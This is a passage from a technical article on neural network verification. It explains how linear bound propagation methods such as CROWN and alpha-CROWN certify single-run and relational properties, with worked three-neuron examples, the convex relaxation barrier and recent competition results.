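# Linear bound propagation for neural network properties that compare several runs

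## Neural network verification and properties that compare several runs

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing inputs one at a time cannot cover it. Much of the demand comes from safety-critical uses, such as collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 prototype networks for such a system and proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

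That requirement concerns one run of the network, meaning one evaluation on one input. Other requirements compare several runs. For example, two loan applicants who differ only in sex should get similar scores, and a single smudge on a camera lens should not make the network fail on every image the camera takes. Linear bound propagation, one of the main tools for neural network verification, encloses each nonlinear unit of the network between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the layers. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) reports that it underlies or assists several established verifiers. It was designed for single runs, and the bounds it computes tend to be loose for requirements that compare runs.

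### Networks, perturbations and margins

A feedforward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function to every component of the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a layer computes

y′ = ReLU(Wy + b).

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative number with zero (the unit is inactive). The output layer often has no ReLU. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a piecewise linear function N from input vectors to output vectors.

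A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. For an input x whose correct class is c, the margin is

margin(x) = N_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of N_j(x),

which is positive when the classification is correct. With two classes a single output is enough, and its sign gives the class.

Verifiers usually check a perturbation ball around a known input x, which is the set of all points x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, so each pixel value in an image may change by up to ε. A network is locally robust at x if it assigns the same class to every point in the ball. When the network classifies x correctly, local robustness is equivalent to a positive margin everywhere in the ball.

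Finding the smallest margin exactly may take too much computation, but a verifier can often find a certified lower bound, which is a number proven to lie below that margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the network may fail somewhere in the ball or the bound may be loose.

### Sound verifiers, complete verifiers and the cost of exactness

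A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always decides the property, given enough time. Methods that rest on linear bounds alone are sound and incomplete. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the practical symptom as a false alarm: the simplified problem has a counterexample that the real network handles correctly. Running the network on the alleged counterexample exposes the error. (Usage varies. For Boetius and Leue a sound verifier reports that a property holds if and only if it does, and a complete one terminates.)

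Incomplete methods are useful because complete verification of ReLU networks is computationally hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that if every unit computed the identity, the whole network would be one affine map, and verification would reduce to linear programming, which is easy. But each ReLU has two cases, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own linear program. Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves the problem in general unless P = NP.

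Their proof translates Boolean formulas into networks. The starting problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of n clauses, each of the form "q₁ or q₂ or q₃", where every q is a variable or its negation. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Negation is then 1 − x, and a clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Add up the clause outputs, and the total is n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A question about Boolean formulas has become a question about whether a network's output can reach n.

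The construction has to force each network input close to 0 or 1. Inputs can lie anywhere in the interval from 0 to 1, and if they are all ½, every clause unit outputs 1, whatever the formula. The paper's condition is that ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) be at most a small tolerance t, but this expression is zero in the middle of the interval, so the condition excludes nothing. The distance from x to the nearer end of the interval is x − ReLU(2x − 1). Requiring this to be at most t fixes the problem, and the rest of the argument then holds.

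Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests whether hard instances depend on exactly aligned weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias. The base network encodes a logical formula in one hidden layer, with four ReLUs per clause plus one inactive unit. Its largest output over inputs between 0 and 1 is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, the gap between the two cases grows in proportion to m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at a noise level of 2⁻¹¹ it stays smaller than the gap, and the chance that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Hence no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial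 time for every base network under this noise, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. The theorem concerns worst-case base networks and leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also prove that computing the network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. This constant involves two runs because it is the largest ratio of output change to input change between two points.

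Exact verification takes longer when a property compares several runs. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, consider encoding the runs as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, this encoding needs an integer variable for each ReLU in each run. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, so twenty runs of one network could need 6,000 integer variables, and solving time can grow exponentially with that number.

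### Relational properties

Banerjee and Singh define a relational property over k runs as a pair (Φ, Ψ). The input condition Φ is a true-or-false statement about k inputs taken together, and the output condition Ψ is a statement about the k outputs. The network satisfies the property if

for all x₁, …, xₖ: Φ(x₁, …, xₖ) implies Ψ(N(x₁), …, N(xₖ)).

A counterexample is a tuple of k inputs whose outputs jointly violate the property, although each output may be acceptable on its own. When k = 1, the property is an ordinary one such as local robustness. Typically, Φ confines each input to its own ball and also links the inputs, for example by requiring the same perturbation for all of them.

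Properties that compare several runs were studied in computer security before they were applied to neural networks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the sequence of states that a system passes through in one execution. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, so each execution can be checked alone. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of traces, so checking it means considering the system's traces together. The paper's standard example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users observe. A single execution cannot reveal a violation, because the evidence is a difference between executions.

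Clarkson and Schneider define k-safety hyperproperties as those whose violations can always be shown with at most k finite traces. Many hyperproperties are not k-safety. One example is a limit on the mean response time over all executions, because enough fast executions could offset any finite collection of slow ones. For a feedforward network, the trace is short. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines it as the list of inputs and outputs of every layer on one input. A relational property over k runs is k-safety, since k inputs that satisfy Φ and violate Ψ are enough to show a violation.

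Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies that run side by side. *CertiFair* (2022), a framework for certifying fairness, applies this idea to neural networks by verifying a "product network". Boetius and Leue give a general construction that puts one small hand-built network in front of the copies, to generate the permitted input tuples from a box, and another behind them, to compute a number that is non-negative exactly when the output condition holds. Any single-run verifier that accepts arbitrary computational graphs can then be applied to the relational property. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, and an incomplete verifier may still do badly on the equivalent problem.

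### What the output condition can look like

The form of Ψ matters a good deal for the choice of method. Consider first a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), one perturbation that an attacker adds to many inputs in the hope that the network misclassifies them. Take k inputs x₁, …, xₖ and let Φ say that the network receives x₁ + δ, …, xₖ + δ for a common δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If the aim is to show that no δ defeats all of them, the output condition is "at least one run is correct":

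margin(x₁ + δ) > 0 or … or margin(xₖ + δ) > 0.

Equivalently, the largest of the k margins is positive for every allowed δ.

A finer question is how many runs stay correct. Let μ(δ) be the number of inputs that the network classifies correctly under the shift δ. Then

k-UAP accuracy = (1/k) · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of μ(δ).

Banerjee and Singh report that if the k inputs are a random sample, this figure supports a statistical estimate of accuracy under a universal perturbation on the whole input distribution. They also treat a case in which the network reads a string of k binary digits from k images, and a faulty input device distorts all the images alike. The Hamming distance between the true string and the string the network reads is the number of positions where they differ, so

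worst-case Hamming distance = k − min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of μ(δ).

The minimum is the same, so a certified lower bound on the number of correct runs also gives a certified upper bound on the Hamming distance.

A statement that at least m of k runs stay correct can be reduced to "at least one" statements. At least m runs stay correct under every δ exactly when every group of k − m + 1 inputs has at least one correct run under every δ. Checking every group can take a lot of computation, since there are 167,960 groups for k = 20 and m = 10.

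The remaining properties limit the difference between outputs. They appear below for a network with one output, where Ω is the input region, η is the tolerated difference, and M is a second network.

| Property | Inputs compared | Output condition |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | x, x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε | −η ≤ N(x) − N(x′) ≤ η |
| Monotonicity in coordinate i | x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, other coordinates equal | N(x′) − N(x) ≥ 0 |
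| Individual fairness | x, x′ in Ω, equal except in a sensitive attribute | −η ≤ N(x) − N(x′) ≤ η |
| Equivalence of N and M | the same x in Ω for both networks | −η ≤ N(x) − M(x) ≤ η |

Global robustness extends local robustness from one known input to a whole region. Fukuda and colleagues motivate it with adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not produce drastically different control actions. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out that no useful classifier can give every pair of nearby inputs the same class, since two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. A definition for classifiers can instead limit the change in the scores, as in the table, add an extra class that means "not robust here", or exempt low-confidence predictions.

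Lipschitz continuity is a related requirement in which the tolerance scales with the distance between the inputs, so the outputs may differ by at most K‖x − x′‖∞. The pair (Φ, Ψ) cannot express this directly because Ψ refers only to outputs. Boetius and Leue therefore allow the output condition to refer to the inputs too.

Fairness can also be defined by the predicted class. Boetius and Leue formalise "dependency fairness" with as many runs as the sensitive attribute has values, and require the same class from all of them. They consider this criterion too simple, since a network that never receives the attribute satisfies it trivially and may still be unfair. For two runs of a two-class network with output f, the same-class requirement is a pair of "or" conditions rather than a limit on a difference: (f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x′) ≥ 0) and (f(x) ≥ 0 or f(x′) ≤ 0).

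Equivalence, unlike the other properties, compares different networks on the same input. It matters when an engineer prunes a network, or replaces its activation functions with polynomials so that it can work on encrypted data. Equivalence is strictly a property of two systems, but Clarkson and Schneider note that such requirements fit their theory if one treats the product of the systems as a single system.

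### A three-neuron network and two questions

A network small enough to check by hand makes it possible to see how far a certified bound lies from the truth. It has one input, three ReLUs in one hidden layer, and one output:

f(x) = −0.25 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.875 ReLU(x − 1) − 1.125 ReLU(x − 3).

A positive output is correct, so f(x) is itself the margin. The ReLUs switch on at −0.5, 1 and 3, and of the eight conceivable combinations of active and inactive units only four occur:

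| Range of x | Active ReLUs | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −0.5 | none | −0.25 |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | first | x + 0.25 |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 | first and second | 0.125x + 1.125 |
| x ≥ 3 | all three | 4.5 − x |

**Question A.** Can one shift d, with |d| at most 1, make both inputs 0 and 4 wrong?

Without a shift, both inputs are classified correctly, with margins f(0) = 0.25 and f(4) = 0.5. Each can be misclassified under some shift, since a shift of −1 gives f(0 − 1) = −0.25 and a shift of +1 gives f(4 + 1) = −0.5. The question is whether a single shift can cause both inputs to be misclassified.

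For input 0, the network receives d, which lies between −1 and 1. The second and third ReLUs contribute nothing in this range, so the output is d + 0.25 if d is at least −0.5, and −0.25 otherwise. It is negative only when d is below −0.25. For input 4, the network receives 4 + d, which lies between 3 and 5. The last row of the table gives an output of 4.5 − (4 + d) = 0.5 − d, which is negative only when d is above 0.5. No d is both below −0.25 and above 0.5, so the true answer is no. Counting an output of zero as wrong would only add d = −0.25 to the first range and d = 0.5 to the second, so the answer would be the same.

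The direct calculation also shows by how much the property holds. The larger of the two margins is smallest where d + 0.25 = 0.5 − d, at d = 0.125, where both margins equal 0.375. This is the exact minimum for Question A, so a certified lower bound can be at most 0.375, and any positive bound proves the answer. The 2-UAP accuracy is one half because some shifts cause one of the inputs to be misclassified, but no shift does this to both.

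**Question B.** If two inputs in [−1, 1] differ by at most 0.1, how far apart can their outputs be?

This is global robustness with Ω = [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1, and the task is to find the smallest η for which it holds. On this region f is flat up to −0.5 and then rises with slope 1, so the outputs never differ by more than the inputs do. The inputs 0 and 0.1 give outputs 0.25 and 0.35, which differ by exactly 0.1, so the smallest η is 0.1. A sound method must return at least this value.

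## How linear bound propagation certifies a single run

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get a certified lower bound on the margin of a single run. It repeats the network's calculation with ranges in place of numbers. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each range with a positive weight and the upper end of each range with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes about twice as much work as running the network once.

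The trouble is that separate ranges do not record how neurons vary together. Let the three-neuron network f receive inputs between 3 and 5, which is the ball of radius 1 around the input 4. The inputs to its ReLUs then lie in [3.5, 5.5], [2, 4] and [0, 2], so all three ReLUs are active, and interval arithmetic gives the lower bound

−0.25 + 3.5 − 0.875 · 4 − 1.125 · 2 = −2.5.

The true minimum is −0.5. The calculation used x = 3 for the first ReLU and x = 5 for the other two, but x cannot have both values at once.

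Linear bound propagation keeps each quantity as an expression in x for as long as possible. In this example that removes the error completely. With all three ReLUs active, the output is

−0.25 + (x + 0.5) − 0.875(x − 1) − 1.125(x − 3) = 4.5 − x,

and its minimum, at x = 5, is −0.5. An approximation becomes necessary only when a ReLU's input can have either sign.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

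Suppose the verifier already has bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the input z of a ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In the remaining case, l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with a linear relaxation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the ReLU is convex, its graph stays below this line between the endpoints, and no valid upper line is lower anywhere in the range. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It is exact for negative z if α = 0 and for positive z if α = 1. No slope is best for every z, so α stays a free parameter.

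On the region [−1, 1], the second and third ReLUs of the three-neuron network are inactive, so f(x) = −0.25 + ReLU(x + 0.5). The input z = x + 0.5 of the first ReLU ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. The upper line for this ReLU is 0.75z + 0.375, where the slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l), or 0.375 here. If the verifier had only the looser bounds −1 ≤ z ≤ 3, the gap would be 0.75. Loose bounds can also make a ReLU look unstable when it is always active or always inactive.

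### Backward substitution and the sign rule

For deeper networks, the verifier has to carry these lines through several layers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give a general recursion, which they call CROWN. Take a network with m hidden layers, and write

zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ and yₖ = ReLU(zₖ), with y₀ = x.

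The output is linear in the last hidden layer, f = Aₘ · yₘ + dₘ, where Aₘ holds the output weights and dₘ the output bias. The verifier now works backwards. At layer k it replaces every component of yₖ with one of its two lines, sz + t, and then substitutes the definition of zₖ. To obtain a lower bound on f, it picks the line by the sign of the component's coefficient in Aₖ:

| ReLU | Coefficient in Aₖ | Slope s | Intercept t |
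|---|---|---|---|
| Active | any | 1 | 0 |
| Inactive | any | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | zero or positive | α | 0 |
| Unstable | negative | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) |

The reason for the sign rule is that a negative coefficient reverses an inequality. To push −3y down, one has to push y up, so the upper line is the right one. If sₖ and tₖ collect the slopes and intercepts of the layer, and ⊙ is multiplication component by component, the recursion is

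Aₖ₋₁ = (Aₖ ⊙ sₖ)Wₖ

dₖ₋₁ = dₖ + Aₖ · tₖ + (Aₖ ⊙ sₖ) · bₖ.

After m steps the expression depends only on the input x, and f(x) ≥ A₀ · x + d₀ for every x in the region. Each step replaces an expression with one that is never larger, so the final bound is sound. Exchanging the two unstable rows gives an upper bound on f in the same way.

The three-neuron network shows the effect of a negative coefficient on the region [0, 2]. There the first ReLU is active, the third is inactive, and the second is unstable, with an input x − 1 between −1 and 1. Its coefficient in f is −0.875, so the lower bound uses the upper line, 0.5(x − 1) + 0.5 = 0.5x. The result is

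f(x) ≥ (x + 0.25) − 0.875 · 0.5x = 0.5625x + 0.25.

The slope parameter does not appear, and the bound's minimum, 0.25 at x = 0, is also the true minimum of f on this region.

Backward substitution adds up all the coefficients of a neuron before relaxing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this helps when bounding a margin, the difference between two class scores. The verifier can start from the difference between the two rows of output weights instead of bounding each score separately and subtracting. If a neuron contributes with weight 2 to one score and 1.9 to the other, only the remaining 0.1 multiplies the relaxation error.

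### Concretisation

The linear bound still has to become a number. Concretisation does this by taking its worst value over the input region. For a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the p-norm, Hölder's inequality gives the answer without any search:

min over ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε of (A₀ · x + d₀) = A₀ · x₀ + d₀ − ε‖A₀‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. If every coordinate may change by up to ε, then p is infinite, q is 1, and the last term is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The worst input is reached by moving each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. For a Euclidean ball, p and q are both 2.

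On [−1, 1], the linear lower bound on the three-neuron network is α(x + 0.5) − 0.25. In the notation above, A₀ = α, d₀ = 0.5α − 0.25, x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so

certified lower bound = 0.5α − 0.25 − α = −0.25 − 0.5α.

A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.75, and a slope of 0 gives −0.25. The second bound is exact because f equals −0.25 for every x up to −0.5. The upper bound is 0.75x + 0.5, and its maximum of 1.25 is also exact.

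### Why the earlier layers come first

The sign rule needs l and u for every unstable ReLU, so the verifier bounds the ReLU inputs layer by layer before it bounds the output. In the first hidden layer, these inputs are linear in x, so concretisation gives their exact ranges. For each later layer, the verifier treats each ReLU input as if it were the output, runs the backward recursion from there, and concretises.

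These preliminary passes account for most of the computation. If every layer has n neurons, bounding one neuron in layer k means multiplying a row vector by about k matrices, which takes on the order of kn² operations. Bounding all n neurons in the layer takes on the order of kn³ operations, and the total over m layers is of order m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues state. The last pass, for a single output, takes only about mn² operations. Their 2018 implementation certified networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A verifier can save time by using interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds, but this loosens every relaxation that depends on them.

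### Forward propagation

The same relaxation also works from the input towards the output. A forward pass stores a linear lower and upper bound in x for every neuron. At a weighted sum, it combines the stored bounds according to the signs of the weights. At an unstable ReLU, it concretises them to obtain l and u, then applies the two lines. Because no layer needs a separate pass, the method takes on the order of mn²n₀ operations for n₀ inputs. This number grows linearly with depth, whereas the backward method's grows quadratically. Because it also grows with n₀, the forward method is attractive for the aircraft networks mentioned earlier, which have five inputs, but much less so for images with thousands of pixels.

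The price is precision, because a forward pass settles the bounds of each neuron before later layers combine them. Let y = ReLU(z) with z between −0.5 and 1.5, and let the next layer compute p = ReLU(y + 1) and q = ReLU(y + 2). Both of these ReLUs are active, so the output q − p is always 1. In the backward pass, the coefficient of y is 1 − 1 = 0, the relaxation of y drops out, and the bound is exactly 1. In the forward pass, q ≥ αz + 2 and p ≤ 0.75z + 1.375, so

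q − p ≥ (α − 0.75)z + 0.625.

The best choice, α = 0.75, gives 0.625. The forward pass lost the cancellation because it subtracted an upper bound on y from a lower bound on the same y.

### DeepPoly, CROWN and the default slope

DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) uses essentially the same backward method as CROWN. It comes from abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximations to what a program can do. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how DeepPoly stores lower and upper bounds for each neuron, both as numbers, l and u, and as linear expressions in earlier neurons. "Backsubstitution" then replaces neurons with their expressions, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), this is faster than computing with general polyhedra, which allow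 arbitrary linear constraints among the neurons.

CROWN grew out of an earlier algorithm, Fast-Lin, that used parallel lines: the lower line had the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues dropped this restriction and proposed a default rule, which is α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2,

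which changes linearly with α, so the minimum is always at 0 or 1.

In tests, the default rule increased the certified radius, which is the largest change ε per pixel that the method could certify. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the average radius was 26 percent larger than with Fast-Lin, but the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds. For a four-layer network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the gain was 21 percent. The method also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Where such a curve is convex, the line through its end points lies above it and a tangent lies below, and the reverse holds where it is concave.

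But a small area does not guarantee a good bound. On [−1, 1] the unstable ReLU of the three-neuron network has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the default rule sets α = 1 and the certified bound is −0.75. Fast-Lin's parallel line, with slope 0.75, would give −0.625, and slope 0 gives the exact −0.25. The area measures the error over the whole range of z, but concretisation evaluates the linear bound at one input, here x = −1, where the line with slope 1 is 0.5 below the ReLU.

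### Optimising the slopes

No fixed rule can foresee which input will decide the bound. Running CROWN or DeepPoly for longer does not help either, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes, because their calculation ends after one pass. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead treat the slopes as variables and look for the best certified bound:

max over α in [0, 1] of min over x in the region of L(x, α).

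L is the linear lower bound from backward substitution, and α now stands for the slopes of all unstable ReLUs. (The paper's own formula has a minimum over α, which is evidently a slip.) The inner minimum is the concretisation formula, so the software can differentiate the whole calculation with respect to α, as it would a training loss with respect to the weights. The algorithm, now known as α-CROWN, takes a gradient step that raises the bound, moves any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end, and repeats.

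For the three-neuron network, the optimisation takes four steps. The bound is −0.25 − 0.5α, so its derivative is −0.5. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1 with a step size of 0.5, α falls to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0, and the bound rises from −0.75 to −0.25. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the optimisation can be stopped after any step.

In a deeper network, the slopes also affect the intermediate bounds l and u, which come from their own backward passes. Better slopes in early layers narrow the ranges between l and u in later layers, which brings the upper lines closer to the ReLUs.

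### The linear program behind the bounds

The slopes have a meaning in linear programming that also reveals the limit of the method. An alternative way to relax an unstable ReLU is to keep all of its linear constraints at once:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle in the (z, y) plane. Minimising the output subject to these constraints on every unstable ReLU, with the weighted sums kept as equations, is a linear program. Its optimum is a certified lower bound on the output.

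Every linear program has a dual, which bounds the objective by adding up the constraints with non-negative weights. Backward substitution computes such a bound. For a neuron with a positive coefficient A, the constraint y ≥ z gets the weight Aα and the constraint y ≥ 0 gets the weight A(1 − α). Their sum is Ay ≥ Aαz, which is the lower line. For a negative coefficient, the constraint for the upper line gets the weight |A|. Each choice of slopes is therefore a feasible solution of the dual, so its value cannot exceed the linear program's optimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best dual solution matches the optimum of the relaxed problem. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes thus give exactly the value of the linear program.

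Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can even give tighter bounds than a linear program whose intermediate bounds are computed with unoptimised slopes and then fixed, as was common practice. α-CROWN improves the intermediate bounds, l and u, along with the output bound. A linear program cannot do this, because the problem is no longer linear when l and u are variables. On a graphics processor, α-CROWN can also compute its bounds in a tenth or a hundredth of the time a linear program takes, which was at least as important as the tighter bounds. A verifier that combines α-CROWN with splitting the problem into cases took an average of 82 seconds on the deepest CIFAR-10 network in their comparison, while the best competitor based on linear programs took 1,846.

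### The convex barrier

Even the best linear program of this type can fail on a true property. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The two ReLUs never add up to more than 2, so g is at least 0.5. Each ReLU input ranges from −2 to 2, however, and the upper lines are 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Together they give g ≥ 0.5 − x₁, hence a certified bound of −0.5. Both coefficients are negative, so there are no slopes to optimise, and the linear program has the same optimum.

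The error comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. The separate ranges of the two ReLU inputs, z₁ and z₂, allow z₁ = z₂ = 2, but z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which cannot exceed 2. The pairs that can occur form a diamond inside the square of pairs that the ranges allow. Relaxing both ReLUs together over the diamond could bound the sum of their outputs above by 2, which would prove g ≥ 0.5.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each nonlinear unit separately in a convex set, including α-CROWN, whether it uses the original linear program or its dual. α-CROWN's advantage over linear programs disappears if one also solves a linear program for each lower and upper bound of every intermediate neuron.

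To see how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved all of these programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of a fast dual method that sets its variables by a rule of thumb and an exact integer-programming solver that was limited to an hour per problem. The table shows the robust error, the share of test images that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classify MNIST digits.

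| Training method and radius | Robust error according to the exact solver | Upper bound, best linear programs | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To improve the certified bound itself, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver gives a range for the first two networks because it ran out of time on many images. Even the top of that range is far below what the best linear programs can certify, so better slopes alone would not have closed the gap. But the third network was trained to have a good certified bound, so its relaxation is nearly accurate and the barrier hardly matters.

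Verifiers can get past the barrier in several ways. *Beta-CROWN* lists kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA as verifiers that relax several neurons jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time but finds tighter constraints, and its fast propagation algorithm beat the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. The leading verifiers mostly split the problem into cases, for example by fixing an unstable ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other.

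### Tighter bounds for Euclidean balls

Recent work keeps more of the shape of the set of possible ReLU inputs. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of looseness. Geometric loss comes from enclosing that set in a larger, simpler one, such as a box. Functional loss comes from using linear bounds that are not the best possible for the simpler set. They show that α-CROWN, given its boxes, has no functional loss but can have severe geometric loss. In the example g, the geometric loss comes from replacing a diamond with a square.

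Boxes are better suited to perturbations bounded separately for each pixel than to those bounded by a Euclidean ball. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that factor is about 55.

An earlier method from the same group, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. This works well for networks whose training keeps their Lipschitz constants small. In other networks, the weight matrices rotate and stretch the ellipsoid, and the axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the result may be much too wide in some directions. The 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, adds the constraint that the ReLU inputs have the form Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This description is exact for the first layer when the input set is a Euclidean ball. Enforcing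 the constraint fully would require solving a large semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices, much slower to solve than a linear program) at every step. The method therefore uses a stronger but simpler condition on the sizes of the matrix entries, which a graphics processor can check quickly. It also optimises the slopes of the linear bounds freely instead of reusing those from α-CROWN.

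Chiu and colleagues tested their method on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without Lipschitz regularisation. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the classification is correct throughout the ball. The method raised it by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier method, and by 27 to 63.5 points with case splitting. The largest improvement was on an MNIST network with adversarial training and radius 0.25, where α-CROWN verified none of the images and SDP-CROWN verified 33 percent. The new method verified 90.5 percent, or 96.5 percent with case splitting. Based on attacks, the most any verifier could reach on this network was 98.5 percent. The gap to this ceiling was larger on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, where the method verified 49 percent of a possible 63.5 percent.

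These experiments all use Euclidean balls. The paper describes an extension of the method to perturbations that limit each coordinate separately, as in Questions A and B, but its main results do not measure the gain.

### Where single-run verification stands

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on common benchmarks and on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with case splitting, won the 2025 edition, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

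α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its score on the 24 regular benchmarks as 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A newcomer, vibecheck, came close with 2,278.6 points, and PyRAT was third with 1,813.6. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It too optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN and splits cases on a graphics processor.

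SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, gives some idea of what bound propagation achieves without case splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and stops if all three fail. It proved 544 properties, a little over a quarter of the total for the winner, α,β-CROWN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor and took part in 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN took part in 24.

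Despite the high scores, verifiers still leave some single-run properties undecided. Ladner and colleagues also report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided. For one of the networks, it left 14 percent undecided.

VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's file format, can express a property that applies the same network more than once, which the format could not do before 2026. The 2026 extended track included benchmarks available only in the new version. Two of them, monotonic_acasxu_2026 and isomorphic_acasxu_2026, have 50 instances each and use the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points on the six extended benchmarks, so no other tool did better on any of them. PyRAT came third, and its developers say it can handle the new properties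 because it uses zonotopes that relate several inputs and networks to one another.

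## Why bounding each run separately loses precision

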